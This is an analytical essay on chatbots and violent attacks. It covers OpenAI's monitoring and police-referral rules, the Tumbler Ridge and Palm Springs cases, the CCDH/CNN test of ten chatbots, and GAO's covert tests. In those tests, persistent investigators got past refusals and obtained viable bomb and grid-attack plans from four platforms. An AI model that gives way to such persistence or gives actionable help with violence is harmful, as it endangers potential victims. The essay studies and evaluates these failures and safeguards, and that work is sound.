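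The April 2026 post describes a broader system in which automated tools, including models that sort text into categories, scan what users write and how they behave. Trained staff then review flagged accounts, looking at the surrounding conversation and behaviour over time. OpenAI acknowledges that a message can seem harmless alone while a pattern within or across conversations suggests something worse. Under the October changes, ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that several such chats may lead OpenAI to pause the account.

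Looking at patterns matters because dangerous users are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000,000 people ask ChatGPT about guns and explosives, and 10 of them plan to harm someone. Suppose also that a filter that judges single messages catches 90% of those 10 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 9 dangerous users and about 10,000 harmless ones. More than 99.9% of the people flagged would be harmless, and there would be too many for the police to sensibly visit.

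Now suppose the filter considers a whole day's questions together, and this cuts the rate of false flags from 1% to 0.01%. If it still catches 9 of the 10 dangerous people, it produces only about 100 false flags, and roughly one flagged person in 12 is dangerous. A small team could read that many accounts carefully.

A real filter might improve much less, because innocent questions also come in groups. Someone planning a New Year's road trip might ask about fireworks laws in several states, shops along the route and guns for target shooting. Livelsberger's questions about amounts of explosive and the anonymous phone fit this explanation worst. Today's system would have had five days to detect the combination. But none of his published questions stated a wish to hurt anyone, so a filter for violent language or fixation could easily have missed them.

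Many users were angry to learn in August 2025 that OpenAI was monitoring conversations in this way. In *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, Al-Sibai complained that the company had buried the news in a long post about mental health. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations and Reporting Content To Police* (2025) noted that the monitoring appeared to contradict OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had recently called for users to have the kind of privacy they have with a therapist, lawyer or doctor.

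The base-rate example strengthens the privacy objection, since nearly everyone whose messages a reviewer reads may have done nothing wrong. People might also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, or asking it for help with them, if they fear the police will find out. OpenAI replies that its reviewers have limited access to user information and work under confidentiality rules. Its defenders could add that therapists may also break confidentiality to protect someone from a serious threat, though therapists don't search a million strangers' private conversations for such threats. Automated scanning seems defensible if people read only a small share of the conversations and the company publishes how often its flags are wrong. OpenAI's October announcement didn't even give the number of accounts it had banned.

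Human review can also fail by clearing someone dangerous, as a woman alleges in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation*, a lawsuit filed in San Francisco on 9 April 2026. According to her complaint, OpenAI deactivated her former boyfriend's account in August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, rejected his appeal and then restored the account the next day. She says he used ChatGPT to produce false psychological reports about her, and that when she reported him in November, OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but never followed up. He was later arrested and charged with communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

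Doe's lawyers allege that the label came from a "Mass Casualty Weapons" classifier that OpenAI has never publicly disclosed. They argue that its existence strongly suggests such content is widespread on ChatGPT. Doe doesn't have the chat logs, and her account of the ban relies on emails that the man copied to her. If the emails are genuine, they show that OpenAI uses the label when it bans people, but not that a dedicated classifier produced it. Even if the classifier exists, such content may not be widespread, because a company might well build one for a danger that is rare but catastrophic.

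The weapons flag may also have been wrong, even though the man was dangerous for other reasons. The complaint describes him as obsessed with breathing and suffocation, subjects that an automated system could confuse with chemical weapons. A reviewer who checked only whether the flag was correct might then have restored the account and missed the stalking.

### Police referral

OpenAI largely decides for itself whether to report a user. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) notes that Canadian and US law allow companies to give personal information to the authorities in an emergency but do not require it. It is unclear what rule OpenAI followed in January 2025. Its later statements show it loosening the threshold for reporting users and committing more firmly to report them.

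| Date | OpenAI's stated rule |
|---|---|
| June 2025, as it later explained | Refer users who pose a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others |
| August 2025 | It "may refer" imminent threats of serious physical harm to others, but does not refer self-harm cases |
| By February 2026 | The risk must still be imminent and credible, but the user need not have discussed the target, means and timing |
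| April 2026 | The same flexible criteria, but OpenAI now says "we notify" the police, without the "may" |

The June 2025 rule became notorious because of a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. That month OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reports that she had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and that about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some saw her writing as a sign of real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police. The leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account but concluded that she did not meet its threshold for a referral. The company told the newspaper that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement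 can cause.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, 18, allegedly killed her mother and stepbrother, then five students and an educational assistant at a school (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, 2026). She then killed herself. OpenAI contacted the police only after it learned of the shooting. When the earlier ban became public, Canadian ministers summoned the company's safety team (The Star, *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures in response to Canada school*, 2026).

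In a letter to the Canadian government on 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that under its current rules the company would have referred the account to the police. She also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had used a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who came back, but it found this account only after Van Rootselaar's name became public.

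O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had adopted the looser criteria several months before the shooting. The company evidently did not go back and refer this account at that time, though it would have met the new standard. After the shooting, OpenAI promised direct contact with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds its automated systems use.

A referral in June 2025 might not have prevented the attack. The police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. A warning from OpenAI could have made them take her more seriously, or it could have made no difference.

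In April, Altman published a letter telling the town he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the authorities. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". He had already asked for a national threshold above which AI companies must report users. OpenAI would then no longer write its own reporting rule and judge its own compliance. But companies might protect themselves by reporting every doubtful case, and the base-rate example suggests there could be a great many.

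OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 and that these referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests or charges. OpenAI has promised a safety report in early 2027 but hasn't committed to publishing those numbers.

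It did link to two news stories as examples. In one, a Brazilian farmer was accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil, and the man spent 54 days in custody. He denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. In the Las Vegas case, the public also saw only the user's messages.

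Livelsberger would have been a difficult case under any version of the policy. In the published questions, he named no victim and threatened nobody, so the June 2025 rule probably wouldn't have covered him. The looser rule would have given a reviewer more room to act, but the reviewer would still have had to infer an imminent danger to others from a list of factual questions. If the reviewer had realised only that he was suicidal, OpenAI's August 2025 policy would have ruled out a referral. A warning could have made more difference than in Tumbler Ridge, because neither the FBI nor the Las Vegas police knew anything about him.

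## Later attacks, lawsuits and government tests of chatbots

In January 2025, OpenAI's defenders could cite Livelsberger's training as a reason to think ChatGPT had taught him little. Investigators in California and Finland soon linked chatbots to two attacks that May, and neither attacker had a background like his.

### Palm Springs and Pirkkala

On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. It killed him, injured four other people and badly damaged the building. The next month, federal prosecutors charged another man, Daniel Park, with supplying him with explosive material. According to the criminal complaint, records from an AI chat application showed that Bartkus had researched how to make powerful explosions. The complaint did not name the application, which may not have been ChatGPT.

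The Palm Springs bombing is a stronger candidate for chatbot uplift than the Las Vegas one. Bartkus asked about the bomb itself rather than about shops and state law, and his bomb did far more damage. But he also seems to have had human help, since prosecutors alleged that Park had experimented with explosives alongside him earlier that year. Park died in custody before trial, so no court weighed what Bartkus had learned from Park, the chatbot or his own experiments.

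Three days after the Palm Springs bombing, a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. All three survived. Investigators reported that he had used ChatGPT while preparing the attack, reportedly including work on a manifesto. A stabbing takes almost no technical knowledge, so a test based on how hard the information is to get would give little cause for concern here. If ChatGPT contributed, it probably helped him develop the idea, though he might have done that just as well in a notebook. Such help would be closer to the effect that threat specialists described to Mother Jones than to anything OpenAI addressed in its defence.

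### The test by the CCDH and CNN

In all three cases, the public knows something about what the attacker asked but very little about what the chatbot answered. Researchers can see a chatbot's answers by asking the questions themselves. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, worked with CNN to do this and published the results in March 2026 as *Killer Apps*.

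The researchers posed as teenagers and tested ten popular chatbots with 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings. SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026) reports that they ran hundreds of tests on the default free versions between 5 November and 11 December 2025.

Eight of the ten chatbots, all but Anthropic's Claude and Snapchat's My AI, helped in more than half of their responses, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. On average, the ten provided "actionable assistance" about 75 percent of the time and discouraged violence in 12 percent of cases, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Claude discouraged violence in 76 percent of its responses. If each chatbot answered the same number of prompts, the other nine did so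 about 5 percent of the time on average.

ChatGPT assisted in 61 percent of cases, according to Harici, a Turkish news site. That is below the average but consistent with the finding that most of the chatbots helped in more than half of cases. The article may not be reliable in every detail, because it attributes to ChatGPT advice about a synagogue bombing that Engadget and ASIS attribute to Google's Gemini.

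Claude refused to help 68 percent of the time, according to DIGIT, a technology news site. Since it discouraged violence in 76 percent of responses, it must have done so without refusing in at least 8 percent. Some of these responses may have combined help with a warning, as OpenAI said ChatGPT did for Livelsberger. A test that counted every warning as a success would overrate such answers.

Much of the help was information anybody could find. ASIS reports that ChatGPT gave campus maps of a high school to users interested in school violence, and schools often put maps on their own websites. Hardly anyone would want a chatbot to provide the map in that conversation, where the context made it dangerous, but the public-information defence would cover it completely. On this point, the test results are harder to excuse than ChatGPT's answers to Livelsberger, because Gizmodo describes the simulated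 users as people who seemed to be planning spectacular violence, while his published questions stated no such purpose.

The test results also raise questions about safe completion. About three months before the test began, ChatGPT had switched to GPT-5, which is supposed to refuse even general information to users who state a harmful purpose. Either the simulated users did not state their purpose clearly enough for the rule to apply, or the model often failed to apply it.

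The test is good evidence that several chatbots ignored obvious warning signs in late 2025, but Gizmodo fairly called the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour. Researchers invented the scenarios, so the 75 percent figure does not measure how often real teenagers get help with real plans, and different scenarios could have produced a quite different number. "Actionable" is also a judgement about a single answer. The researchers did not test whether a teenager could do anything with the answer that he couldn't have done with a search engine, so the test is poor evidence about uplift.

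### The Government Accountability Office's covert test

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, went further and checked whether the answers would work. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had asked it to examine malicious uses of commercial AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated 16 October and released on 18 November, describes covert tests conducted in spring 2026 on the four most-used platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok.

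After talking to experts, GAO chose two scenarios: a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and labelled them A to D, without revealing which was which. According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), the investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They planned to stop a test once a platform gave potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any.

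All four tests ended in under 12 hours with information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack.

| Platform | Type of attack | Target suggested | Timing suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Vehicle bomb | A specific hotel | Exact date and time |
| B | Vehicle bomb | A specific convention centre | Exact date and time |
| C | Drone attack on the grid | Specific substations | None |
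| D | Firearms attack on the grid | Specific substations | Season of the year |

The bomb plans have much in common with Livelsberger's attack. One named a hotel, and *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that one platform suggested renting a vehicle and picking up supplies on the way. But Livelsberger appears to have already had a plan and used ChatGPT to fill in facts, while the platforms GAO tested also proposed targets and dates. Both bomb plans also included ways to avoid police attention, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). GovAI had suggested that safety tests might neglect this kind of help.

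GAO reports that its prompts triggered refusals, removal of information or account suspensions on every platform, but that it still got the information. Livelsberger apparently met much less resistance, since ChatGPT answered nearly all of his questions when reporters tried them without any tricks. The GAO work therefore mainly tests how well chatbots withstand a persistent user seeking something they are supposed to refuse.

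To check the plans, the investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and a specialist from an association of electric companies. They also visited suggested locations, looked for the suggested materials in shops and checked whether buying them would trigger any reporting requirement, Brinsa writes. They did not build anything. Kevin Walsh, a GAO director, said the experts had confirmed that the suggested explosives would detonate and that the attack on the grid would have an effect, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

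The plans also contained mistakes. Mascaro reports that one put roads in the wrong place and another overlooked high walls that would have hidden the targets. Brinsa adds that a platform proposed a convention centre on a date when it had no event. An attacker who visited the site would probably notice and correct such errors, so they make the plans less useful but not useless. GAO's definition of "viable" allows for such errors because it required only that someone could probably act on a plan based on the platform's answers, not that the attack would succeed.

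GAO ran only one test on each platform, which is too few to compare them. Even a platform that fails one attempt in twenty could have failed GAO's single test. But all four platforms failed, which would happen only about 6 percent of the time if each had an even chance of passing. The tests are therefore good evidence that a determined person could often get such information in spring 2026, but almost no evidence about which company's safeguards were best.

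### What the companies replied

All four companies told GAO that they had improved their products since the tests. Google said GAO had tested earlier models, and SpaceXAI said it worked to improve safety with each release. Anthropic wrote that it could not verify the findings, but it did not dispute that a determined tester can sometimes get harmful content out of an AI system. FedScoop quotes the company as saying it designs its safeguards "on the assumption that any single protection can be defeated". Later safeguards therefore have to catch what the first one misses.

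There is a little evidence about those later layers. Brinsa reports that one company suspended GAO's covert account after testing had ended, and that two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day. GAO could not tell whether the deletions were safeguards or errors. Brinsa considers the suspension too late because the user already had the plan. It was too late to withhold the information, but carrying out an attack takes longer than getting the information, and Livelsberger waited five days. A company that spots a plan a day late can still call the police, so the speed of account monitoring and referral matters at least as much as whether the model refused.

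OpenAI replied that it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found that three, or just under 1 percent, fell short of its current policy. Walsh told FedScoop that one company, which he did not name, had sorted more than 300 prompts into roughly equal thirds: harmless answers, refusals and redirections towards something less harmful. But he said, "We got the nefarious information that we were after."

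OpenAI and GAO could both be right, depending on where the dangerous information was. If it was in the three bad responses, OpenAI's policy was sound and the model broke it in rare but important cases. If it was spread across the other 322, each response was acceptable alone, but the policy didn't account for the information they provided together. The second problem is worse, because training the model to follow the policy more closely wouldn't fix it. Livelsberger's questions raised the same problem. OpenAI could clarify which problem occurred by saying whether the three responses were enough to produce the plan.

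Walsh concluded more broadly that the products "are not fully in the control of the companies that are operating them". Emma Pierson had made a similar criticism after Las Vegas, when the evidence was one question that ChatGPT refused to answer for a reporter but may have answered for Livelsberger. GAO's evidence is much stronger, because the platforms refused to provide the information before providing it, which shows that the companies meant to withhold it.

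### Whether GAO measured uplift

GAO accepts part of OpenAI's earlier defence, saying the information "wasn't new", but it adds that the platforms turned it into viable plans within hours rather than weeks or months. By this account, the platforms helped by finding, selecting and combining public facts, much as Byman and Subrahmanian had argued.

This may well be true, but the test could not show it, because GAO timed only the chatbots. To measure uplift, it would have needed a second group of investigators doing the same task with only a search engine, and experts who graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the experts judged 8 of 10 chatbot plans viable. If they also passed 7 of the 10 search-engine plans, the uplift would be small, however alarming the chatbot plans were. If they passed only one, the uplift would be very large.

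The test measured accuracy as well as willingness to answer, since experts checked the answers and found them largely correct. GAO found that neither refusals nor factual errors could be relied on to limit the help a chatbot gives. It is still unclear how much chatbots add to what other sources provide, and how hard it is to carry out a plan once someone has one. GAO cautions that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience, and its investigators presumably had more patience and better access to experts than most would-be bombers.

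One real case suggests that this gap can be wide. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried and failed to use its model to build missiles, according to ABC News. But missiles are much harder to build than a crude bomb, so the failure is only slightly reassuring about attacks like the one in Las Vegas.

GAO concluded that its investigators "could have caused grave harm" to the country's security and economy if they had been malicious. Hassan said that someone would eventually use AI to plan and carry out a major attack unless Congress acted. She is due to take over as chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee in January 2027, and Mascaro reports that one of her first hearings will be about AI risks and ways to improve safety. The senators could usefully ask the companies when their systems first flagged GAO's accounts, and whether anyone would have called the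 police.

### The states' lawsuits

States have taken legal action against OpenAI without waiting for Congress. Florida's criminal investigation in April 2026 concerned ChatGPT's role in one shooting, and OpenAI responded that the information ChatGPT gave was publicly available. Florida sued the company in June, and eight more state attorneys general filed suits on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The alleged harms include encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and assisting or failing to discourage suicide and violence.

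The suits therefore largely concern OpenAI's duty to be honest with customers. The public-information defence is much less useful to OpenAI here, because a chatbot could repeat only public facts and still be less safe than its maker claimed. OpenAI reportedly responded instead that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

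A claim that a company misled consumers also avoids much of the difficulty of proving but-for cause. A victim who sues for compensation generally has to show that the company's conduct caused the injury, which would be very hard in a case like Las Vegas. A state suing over deception can usually argue its case without proving that a particular conversation led to an attack.

The CCDH's results concern simulated teenagers and the free version of ChatGPT, so they could help the states. GAO's results may help less. OpenAI can point out that it has publicly admitted some weaknesses, as it did in August 2025. Such admissions make it harder to accuse the company of deceiving anyone about its safeguards. The states would then have to show that its reassurances to parents and other customers outweighed the admissions in its technical posts.

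The Las Vegas bombing would be a weak example for the states to use, because Livelsberger was an adult and apparently wasn't relying on any promise that ChatGPT was safe.
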